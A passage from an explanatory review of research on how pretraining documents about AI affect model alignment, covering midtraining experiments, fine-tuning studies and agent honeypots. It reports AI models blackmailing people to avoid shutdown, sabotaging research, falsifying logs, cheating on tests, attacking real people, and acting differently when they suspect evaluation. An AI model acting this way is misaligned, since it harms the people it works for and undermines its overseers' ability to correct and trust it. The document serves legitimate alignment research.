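All the models then had the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. The table gives misalignment rates before and after post-training. The later tests used a system prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The last two rows come from additional models that got a smaller number of misaligned documents late in training.

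| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
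| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |

Training on the aligned documents put the base model 36 percentage points below the unfiltered one on the article questions, and most of that gap, 25 points, remained after identical post-training. Results on the textbook questions were nearly the same. This is good evidence that text about AI can cause a difference in disposition that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove.

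### The awkward results

The model given misaligned documents throughout training ended up second best of the main four, though it should have been the worst if models simply copied the AIs they read about. Before post-training, its misalignment rate was only six points above the unfiltered model's on the article questions and no different on the textbook questions. After post-training, its rate was 13 points lower than the unfiltered model's.

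Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, as other researchers have found with toxic text. That may be so, but the model's misalignment rate had already fallen substantially early in midtraining, even though the proportion of misaligned documents in its training data had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this drop.

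Adding about 500 million tokens of misaligned documents at the end of base training raised the rate far more than spreading 5.5 billion tokens throughout. After post-training, the model given the late documents was still 9 points above the unfiltered model, down from 29, so bad examples can have a lasting effect. But the stories that people worry about are scattered throughout pretraining, which is more like the spread-out condition, where the added documents did no lasting harm.

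The comparison with the filtered model is better evidence about naturally occurring text. That model's rate was 14 points lower before post-training and 6 points lower afterward. But the filter was deliberately broad. It removed documents that mentioned AI companies or technical terms such as "transformer", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". The difference could therefore come from removing almost any kind of writing about AI, not just stories about villains.

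Random guessing would give a rate of 50%. The unfiltered base model's 45% is close to that, and it also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position over the other, so some of its apparent misalignment may come from failing to weigh the options. Only the models given misaligned documents late in training clearly preferred the harmful action.

### How broad is the disposition?

There were about 2,800 aligned documents for each article question, so a low rate on those questions could come from learning the answers. The textbook questions only partly solve this problem, because the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets, and both ask what an AI should do in a high-stakes situation with two options. The models had also practised multiple-choice questions in midtraining.

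Tice and colleagues found weaker effects when the training text was less like the test. Midtraining on fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, had much less effect than the documents written to match the test. Much of a story is plot and scenery, so the fiction may just have contained fewer useful examples. Still, the weak effect makes it harder to believe that stories about villainous AIs such as HAL 9000 do a great deal of harm.

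On personality tests, the base model given aligned documents scored lower than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but the two differed only minimally on the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure, such as agreeableness and openness. Post-training then removed most of the effect on Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The lasting effect was a tendency to choose the safe action when an AI faces a dangerous temptation, which is much narrower than a change of character.

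The aligned documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

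The earlier calculation about the programmer and the saboteur suggests why good dispositions from pretraining may help so little here. Each harmful example multiplied the odds of a saboteur by 50. If pretraining had made the saboteur a thousand times less likely, two more harmful examples would have offset that, and a fine-tuning dataset contains far more.

The later training in this experiment also did little to oppose the disposition that the researchers were measuring. It included no RL, and most of its safety examples dealt with users asking for toxic or dangerous material, not with AIs seeking power or deceiving their developers. All the results in the table are therefore compatible with the view of the AI Futures Project, which expects long RL on difficult tasks to outweigh pretraining. OpenAI found that RL could outweigh the effect of midtraining on documents that Tice and colleagues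 had produced.

Models may also be able to score well without special documents. OLMo 3 is an open model of similar size, and Tice and colleagues largely copied its post-training recipe. With the same system prompt, it had a misalignment rate of 13% on the article questions, and its predecessor, OLMo 2, had a rate of 8%. These models had different pretraining, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that other training choices can matter as much as the aligned documents did.

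The scenarios were hypothetical, and the models had no tools to carry out their choices. Training each model cost about $35,000, so Tice and colleagues trained only one copy of each, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. They didn't run a blocked-route test, so their results are about dispositions rather than goals.

### Do models spring back?

Post-training might also suppress a disposition without removing it, in which case more training could bring it back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models generally tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, a tendency they call *elasticity*.

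Their argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it. They use compression to measure how well a model fits each dataset it has learned from, and derive a rule for what happens when a small amount of new training disturbs it:

size of dataset × loss of fit to that dataset ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the disturbance should damage the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the soft spring stretches much further than the stiff one.

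The derivation treats the model as if it had learned from all the data at once, so it leaves out any effect of training order. In practice, the order of the data can matter a lot, not just its size, as shown by the results of adding misaligned documents late in training.

In experiments, Ji and colleagues also saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers was easier, with a lower prediction error, in all 27 comparisons. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, but all 27 would be unlikely to point the same way by chance.

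In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive but became negative faster. The same happened with safe and unsafe answers to questions. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The negative reviews make this hard to interpret, because a model trained on them should become more negative whether or not it is returning to its pretraining behaviour. Ji and colleagues note that the decline slowed after the initial drop, and they attribute this to the models nearing their pretrained state. The slowdown fits their theory, but it would also occur if the models had nearly finished learning to write negative reviews.

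A fairer test of whether a model reverts to its old dispositions is to train it further on something unrelated. Tice and colleagues did this with nearly 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. If post-training had only hidden the old dispositions, misalignment rates should have moved back towards those of the base models, but they generally stayed where post-training had left them.

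The two sets of results are compatible if a model returns easily to its pretraining behaviour when new training pushes it that way, but not when the training is neutral. The models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining, so training on them again may have been an unusually mild disturbance. Even so, the result counts against the idea that models always tend to revert to pretraining behaviour, because the changes from post-training were as durable as the differences from the documents.

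### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied the fine-tuning instead. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two instruction datasets that developers had used to fine-tune them. They trained each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds. A habit that comes from the fine-tuning data should appear in both models when they are trained on that data, while one that comes from the pretrained model should persist whichever dataset is used.

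The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much of something to allocate, then asked again after mentioning the figure 74%. A model with the bias gives a higher answer the second time. Scores run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no consistent effect.

The fine-tuned models' biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models in different ways and measured how distinct the groups' biases were, on a scale where 0 means overlapping and 1 means perfectly separate. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Even 0.104 is low, which means the groups overlapped a lot.

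One bias shows how fine-tuned models may inherit dispositions from pretraining. People tend to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, and to reject a good one if they don't. On the part of the test that used valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After fine-tuning on their original data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. When the researchers swapped the data, most of the OLMo models still scored negative and most of the T5 models positive. So the bias hardly existed before fine-tuning, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction. Pretraining therefore shaped the result of later training in a way that testing only the base models would have missed.

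The experiment doesn't show which feature of the pretrained models mattered, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their text. The researchers also fine-tuned them by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original weights unchanged, which may have helped earlier dispositions survive. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned in full.

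Nobody was trying to change these habits, which is probably also relevant. Instruction data train a model to answer questions and mostly neither encourage nor discourage anchoring.

### Concern for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals, partly because developers put little effort into training models for or against it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents that presented attention to animal welfare as a normal part of competent decision-making. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then tested both copies on 26 questions about situations affecting animals, and a third model graded the answers.

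The model copy trained on documents scored 77%, against 40% for the copy trained on questions and answers. The documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the gap doesn't show that documents are a better format. The gap also closed quickly during unrelated instruction training. The scores were 48% and 42% after 2,500 examples, and both were about 52% after 5,000.

The second copy's score had risen by 12 points during training that had nothing to do with animals, so the test seems to measure general skill at answering questions as well as compassion. That makes it hard to say how much compassion either copy had left, but the first copy's fall from 77% to 48% is too large to dismiss.

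Some effects faded, but in a separate comparison, one remained after instruction training. Models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people.

The main effect did not last here, whereas the effect of aligned documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues survived training on more than two million conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters, since they added their documents to a model that had already had instruction training, while Tice and colleagues added theirs to a base model. But order can't be the whole explanation, because in another of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, which did start from a base model, ordinary supervised fine-tuning again cut compassion scores sharply, while RL with AI feedback did not.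 The amount of text may matter more. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents came to about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the smallest amount that Tice and colleagues used.

### When later training takes a side

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested more directly what kind of later training a disposition can survive. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter whose rules for sharing out work ignore price, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. In the main experiment, they midtrained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens.

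The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the lowest price always pointed to the same crew. In later tests where the two conflicted, the models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those that had read about saving money chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

This is close to the case where two motives earn equal rewards. The fine-tuning examples favoured neither motive, so the model acted on the one it had picked up earlier. Unlike the models in the Alice and Bob experiments, these models got their motives from documents rather than ready-made answers, although many of the documents included examples of clerks making decisions.

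Baines and colleagues changed the result by replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. In the models that had read about the charter, the share of choices that followed it fell from 90% to 13%. In the models that had read about saving money, the share that went to the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. These drops are less surprising given that the other 98% of the examples did not distinguish between the motives, so the only fine-tuning evidence for one motive over the other favoured the opposite one.

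The effect also depended on the post-training method. In a smaller model, training on text about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when they used RL and the model answered without reasoning first. In the RL case, the model mostly chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues note that pretraining may already have inclined models towards profit. If so, RL may have strengthened the more common motive at the expense of the newer one, as the policy-gradient calculation would predict. These results mostly come from single training runs in one artificial setting, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

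Together, the experiments suggest that text can leave a model with fairly specific dispositions, such as which option an AI should choose or which way a judgement leans. These can last through extensive supervised fine-tuning and preference training if that training doesn't address the same choice. Even a little training that does address it can reverse them, and RL may weaken them without any contrary examples. Dispositions from small amounts of text are less likely to last, as the fading of concern for animals shows.

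A model can also lose a disposition but keep the related knowledge. After the 164 contrary examples, the models that had read about the charter still described and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, but they chose the cheapest crew in most test cases. Developers who only asked such a model about its principles would conclude that the midtraining had worked.

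## Whether they carry over to agents that use tools

In most experiments so far, the model only had to write an answer, often by picking from a list of options. An agent with tools, such as an email account, has to choose what to do without a list. It acts by sending a message or running a command, and it may come across a chance to misbehave halfway through another job.

Two laboratories have trained models on documents about well-behaved AIs and then tested them as agents that use tools. OpenAI found that the documents made no overall difference to its agents. Anthropic found that its documents cut one kind of misbehaviour, blackmail, by more than two-thirds. The laboratories used different documents, later training and tests, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

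### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of the misaligned documents, and gave the third no extra documents. One of the aligned documents is a film summary in which an AI called Astra checks code written by another AI, Quill, and stays honest about what it finds.

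All three versions then had the same reasoning training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents. The finished models were about equally good at science questions and competitive programming, so differences in ability can't explain differences in behavior.

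The documents clearly affected answers to the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues wrote. The model trained on good examples did best, followed by the model without documents and then the model trained on bad examples. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. But they remained after RL, which the original experiment did not include, so this is better evidence that the effect persists.

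The researchers also ran seven chat tests. One checked whether the models followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Another continued real ChatGPT conversations that tended to provoke deception, and a third posed difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law. On five of the seven, the models scored about the same whether the AIs in their training documents had behaved well or badly. The model trained on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples on a blackmail scenario, but worse on the difficult trade-offs.

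Both of these models did at least as well as the model without documents on all seven chat tests. As in the original experiment, even documents about badly behaved AIs could improve a model's conduct. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document makes the subject of alignment more salient to the model, which may then learn good conduct more efficiently during RL.

Chat scores also rose during RL on every test except blackmail, although the RL rewarded only correct answers. This fits poorly with the AI Futures Project's expectation that practice on neutral tasks encourages a drive for power. But the exception matters because blackmail is the chat test in which the model has the most to gain from power over someone else.

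The researchers used two groups of tests for agents. The first, from the evaluation company Apollo Research, checks for covert actions such as breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. The second consists of programming problems with no honest solution, such as those requiring a running time that no program could achieve, so a model that passes must have cheated.

The three models' average scores on these agentic tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on good examples did best on tests of log falsification and collusion between agents, but worst on a test of verifying long documents. With this many tests, each model would probably come first on a few by chance.

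Tice was more optimistic in a published response, pointing out that some differences had survived a large amount of RL and that aligned behaviour had increased on the covert-action tests closest to the documents. Tice's team had also written the documents in about three days to answer a narrower question, so better ones might do more for agents. This argument is reasonable, but the favourable agentic tests are weak evidence because they were picked out after the results were known.

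The response also conceded that descriptions of good conduct seem to carry over less easily to an agent's conduct than to a model's answers. It further conceded that most of the effect probably came from making the subject salient, not from selecting a character, since documents about bad AIs usually helped as much as documents about good ones. This counts against the simplest version of the persona view, in which a model becomes like the AIs in its training text.

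### Why did Claude blackmail people?

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed people to avoid a shutdown. In one version, an AI agent with access to a company's email was instructed to serve American interests. It read in the emails that a man named Kyle was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. Researchers call a test like this a *honeypot* because it gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Other honeypots gave the agent a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

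The blackmail scenario partly resembles a blocked-route test, because the wipe would stop the agent from doing its job and blackmail is another way to carry on. But the job came from its instructions, so the agent could have inherited from pretraining at most a willingness to use blackmail as a means.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the behaviour of Claude 4, the family of models that Anthropic was then offering:

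1. Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
2. Other training, such as training for ability, had produced a bad habit that spread.
3. Safety training had gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

They conclude that the third explanation is largely right. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot. In their account, an agent with tools was in a situation its safety training had barely covered, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would be expected to. They think it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction.

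### Changing the AI's name

One of their tests changed only the name of the AI in the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research, and did so significantly more often under other, randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

This is a direct test of the name's effect, and it shows that some of the safety training was tied to the Claude character. It doesn't show what the model falls back on without that character. A model given a different name may conclude that it is meant to play a role, such as an AI from science fiction or a ruthless employee from a thriller. The sabotage that remained under the name Claude needs another explanation, since that name should have led the model to act as the trained character.

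Another result suggests that a model can differ from the character its training documents describe. After training on documents about Claude, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thought than when asked what it thought itself. Kutasov and colleagues found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product.

### Stories that have nothing to do with blackmail

If the model was falling back on expectations from pretraining, changing those expectations should change what it does. To test this, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about admirable AIs, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. A pretrained model had written the stories from a prompt that included Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's document about how Claude should think and behave. A comparison model was trained without the stories. Training on the stories significantly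 reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots, even though the stories weren't written to resemble them.

The researchers then used more text, and more varied text, including imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution. With a large set of such documents and an emphasis on positive stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as they increased the text to about 350 million tokens.

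Some of the stories showed an AI character with what the researchers call good mental health. The character sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation, and the narration describes its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour in honeypot tests by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

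These experiments are good evidence that documents can change what an agent does with its tools, even when the documents describe quite different situations. They are weaker evidence that the good conduct in the stories caused the change. The basic comparison was with a model that got no extra documents. OpenAI found that both of its models trained on documents did substantially better on blackmail than its model without them, even though one was trained on stories about AIs behaving badly. A model trained on such stories might have improved in Anthropic's experiments too.

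Some results suggest that the content mattered. Documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour more when they imitated ordinary pretraining text. Models whose stated values were closer to the constitution also blackmailed less. But models trained on more text tended to do better on both measures, so the amount of training may partly explain this relationship.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

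Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing the fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios like the honeypots. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots only from 22% to 15%.

The examples worked much better when the AI in them explained its ethical reasons. To produce these explanations, the researchers added instructions when generating the responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instructions before training. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

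They then matched that result with only 3 million tokens of a different kind of data, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. Claude suggests ways to speed up the approvals, but says the people responsible for the grid should set the limit. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

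So a disposition learned in conversation can carry over to an agent with tools. This complicates the explanation that Claude 4 blackmailed people because its safety training lacked tools, because the advice data had no tool use either and training on it nearly eliminated the problem. The lack of reasoning about hard ethical choices in the earlier training may have mattered as much as the lack of practice with tools.

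In another experiment, the researchers took RL tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of tools that the model didn't need, and made the system prompts more varied. With these changes, behaviour on the honeypots improved somewhat faster during training. Since the researchers made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

The advice data also seems to have had a broader effect than training on imitation honeypots. The experimental model trained on it did better on a general assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on imitation honeypots. Among Anthropic's products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on imitation honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

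### Did the effect survive reinforcement learning?

To test whether the documents' effect lasts, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on documents about the constitution. Of these, one had the same ordinary fine-tuning, one was fine-tuned on examples of harmless behaviour, and one on conversations about the model's values. All four then went through RL. The benefits of the documents and the better fine-tuning lasted, and the researchers report that combining them with RL produced a better final model.

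They also use this experiment to argue against the first two explanations for the blackmail. Behaviour improved during RL, even in the version without documents, so they infer that RL didn't cause the problem. But they had chosen RL tasks that targeted harmlessness, because those were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The improvement is some evidence against the first explanation, that training in good behaviour had backfired, but little evidence for or against the second, which concerns training for other purposes.

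To test the second explanation, researchers would have to give a model RL on coding, mathematics and other ordinary tasks, without any safety training, and see whether blackmail became more common. OpenAI did something close to this, and during RL, behaviour improved on all of its chat tests except the one for blackmail. That is far from showing that training for ability causes blackmail, but it leaves the possibility open.

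### The missing pretraining run

Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name, added documents, replaced the fine-tuning examples and altered the RL tasks. Each change affected how often a model misbehaved, and these experiments directly test what can make an agent better or worse. They inferred where the blackmail originally came from by looking at what fixed it. They started with pretrained models and never pretrained one without the science fiction they suspected of causing the blackmail.

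The inference is plausible, since the model's behavior had to come from somewhere and the safety training didn't cover this situation. But good stories could reduce blackmail even if bad stories had never caused it, by giving the model a disposition it lacked.

A direct test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one without stories about dangerous AIs, and give both Claude 4's post-training. If those stories caused the blackmail, the model trained without them should blackmail less often. The filtered model from Tice and colleagues comes closest, but their filter was much broader and the model had no tools.

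Even that experiment could miss the relevant text. People blackmail each other in crime novels, court reports and history books, and the scenario gives the agent both a motive and a secret to use. Claude explained its decision to use Kyle's affair by saying that a wipe would end its ability to serve American interests. A human character with the same assignment could reason the same way. If the model learned blackmail from writing about people, it could still learn it from a pretraining corpus that never mentions robots.

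### Why the two laboratories got different results

The main experiments differ in almost every respect except the amount of text.

| | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | An AI chooses a good or bad action in a high-stakes situation | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories about admirable AIs |
| Amount of text | About 340 million tokens | 14 million tokens of stories at first, later up to about 350 million tokens of mixed documents |
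| Main comparison | Opposite documents, and no documents | No documents |
| Fine-tuning afterwards | Reasoning, without safety training | Ordinary chat and tool use, in some versions with examples of good conduct |
| RL | Mathematics, coding and reasoning questions | Tasks that reward harmless behaviour |
| Tests of agents | Covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks | Blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime |

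OpenAI's researchers wondered whether 340 million tokens had been too few. Anthropic got a significant effect from 14 million tokens of stories, so a shortage of text probably isn't the main reason the results differed, though the two groups used different models.

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Both laboratories used a version of the blackmail scenario, which OpenAI counted among its chat tests, and in both cases the model trained on documents about good AIs did better. OpenAI's null result comes from tests of covert actions and impossible programming tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks encourage cheating. Stories about kind AIs might make a model less likely to blackmail someone without affecting whether it fakes a test result.

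Later training probably matters as well. Anthropic's RL rewarded the conduct its documents described, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Baines and colleagues found that documents help most when later training encourages the same behavior. In one experiment with their AI clerks, they fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. The other two appeared only in the documents, which raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in the largest model but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules but included no examples of clerks following them.

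They also observed what can happen when RL rewards behavior regardless of the motive. A model that could reason before answering used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. OpenAI's agents may likewise have kept the ideas from the documents without acting on them.

The documents also differ in which AIs they describe. Many of Anthropic's were about Claude by name, and the name-swap test shows that the name affects behaviour. OpenAI's described the choices of other AIs, such as Astra, which may have made its model less likely to associate them with itself. Both companies' documents gave reasons for good behaviour, with OpenAI's explaining why the AI had rejected the alternative.

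Finally, Anthropic's researchers tried many versions of their data and kept what worked, while OpenAI tested a single set of documents that another team had written quickly. The best of many results tends to look better than it would if the experiment were repeated, particularly if the researchers chose it using the same tests they report. A more informative comparison would combine Anthropic's documents with OpenAI's RL, and OpenAI's documents with Anthropic's RL, then run both sets of tests on all the resulting agents.

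### Does the agent know it is in a test?

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or just differently. If some training documents make tests easier to recognise, they could improve a model's scores without improving its dispositions.

Models now very often consider whether they are being evaluated. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which presents evidence from pre-release tests that people are losing some of their ability to monitor AI agents. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

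A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

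It isn't obvious whether safety tests make agents look better or worse than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in both settings, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but agents did much better when told the test's true purpose and much worse when told a false one. An agent in the blackmail scenario might likewise suspect a test but think it was a test of determination, and its score would then overstate how readily it would blackmail a real person.

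Newer models may respond more strongly to such hints. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment in which a line added to a task said that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result fits what Hsu and Arnesen found, since the line hinted at the purpose of the test. However, the experiment used a single scenario, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

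Test awareness could also explain why documents about good AIs and documents about bad ones both improved the model's chat scores in OpenAI's experiment. Both sets describe the same kinds of situation that safety researchers build into tests, so either could help a model work out what a test is for. OpenAI's researchers list greater test awareness as a possible effect of midtraining and recommend controlling for it.

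The same problem could affect Anthropic's experiments, though Kutasov and colleagues don't list it among their limitations. They used models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so the models could not have been trained on descriptions of it. A model could still suspect a test because the man about to wipe it has left evidence of an affair in the inbox. Such recognition is a likelier explanation for the gains from practising on imitation honeypots than for the gains from the advice data, which look much less like the test.

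Researchers could check this by repeating the tests after telling every model what the tests are for. If the documents mainly help a model recognise tests, the models trained without them should catch up. If the gap remains, the documents have probably changed something else.

Bad behaviour can still be evidence of misalignment when the agent thought the situation was unreal. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence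 of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

More realistic tests would reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. The models could not reliably tell these scenarios from real use. Running OpenAI's three models through similar tests would show whether the documents had no effect on its agents or whether the agents' guesses about the tests had hidden an effect.

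## How prompts and scaffolds bring out inherited habits

Anthropic's researchers changed the AI's name in the prompt for their sabotage test, and the model behaved worse even though its weights were unchanged. Most companies that build agents can't change the weights either, because they start from a finished model and control only the scaffold. If pretraining left habits in the model, the prompt and scaffold may determine which of them appear.

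### One model, many goals

The simplest scaffold, as Backlund and Petersson (2025) explain in *Vending-Bench*, just has the model call tools in a loop. At step t, the model chooses action aₜ with probability

p_θ(aₜ | g, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

Here g stands for the instructions, each o is an observation, each earlier a is an action the agent has taken, and θ stands for the weights, which don't change during the job.

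The goal usually comes from the prompt, as with the simulated Valentine's Day party, and the model supplies its own way of pursuing it. But a prompt can also dictate how the model pursues the goal, and a model may have preferences that nobody wrote into the prompt.

The formula also includes the agent's own past actions. A habit that appears early in a job becomes part of the text the model continues, which can make it more likely to recur.

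### Three investigations with the same decisions

In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) tested how much an agent's manner depends on the story around its task. They built three text games with the same sequence of decisions. In the first, a school student investigates a disease outbreak on a tropical island. In the second, a support engineer traces an IT fault. In the third, a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

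Each game has four stages, in which the agent classifies, identifies, traces and resolves the problem. At every turn the agent can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another place. It can use each source only once per stage, and between stages the game erases everything from the agent's context except its last answer.

The researchers also gave each agent one of ten personas, short descriptions of a learning style such as careful and systematic or quick and intuitive. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B through seven cases per game, three times with each persona, for a total of 1,890 sessions. The table gives the range of the three models' averages. The remaining actions were moves.

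| Share of actions | Disease outbreak | IT fault | Diamond theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 21–27% | 52–63% | 36–46% |
| Talking | 29–39% | 6–8% | 14–21% |
| Testing | 3–6% | 4–7% | 14–19% |

For reading, talking and testing, the story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation between sessions as the persona did. The persona accounted for more than the story only for movement in Llama, and the difference was slight. Personas affected behaviour within each game, but the effect rarely carried over to another. A classifier trained to recognise the personas in one game identified them in another only 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

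The size of these ratios depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose. The three settings differ greatly, while the ten learning styles are fairly mild. An agent told never to speak to anyone would presumably have talked less in every game. Wang and colleagues tried blunter instructions, telling GPT-4o to spend at least 60% of its actions on one activity. The model did more of that activity in eight of nine combinations, but the amount still varied between games about as much as without the instruction.

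They argue that the habits are not sensible adaptations, because two of the three tended to go with less success. In the IT game, all three models succeeded more often when they read more, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.35. In the disease game, GPT-4o succeeded less often when it talked more (−0.29), and in the detective game, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded less often when it tested more (−0.25). The results for the other models are less clear. Llama did slightly better when it talked more in the disease game (0.18), and GPT-4o's success in the detective game was almost unrelated to how much it tested (0.04). An agent might also talk more because it is already stuck, in which case the talking didn't cause the failure.

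### Personas that name an action

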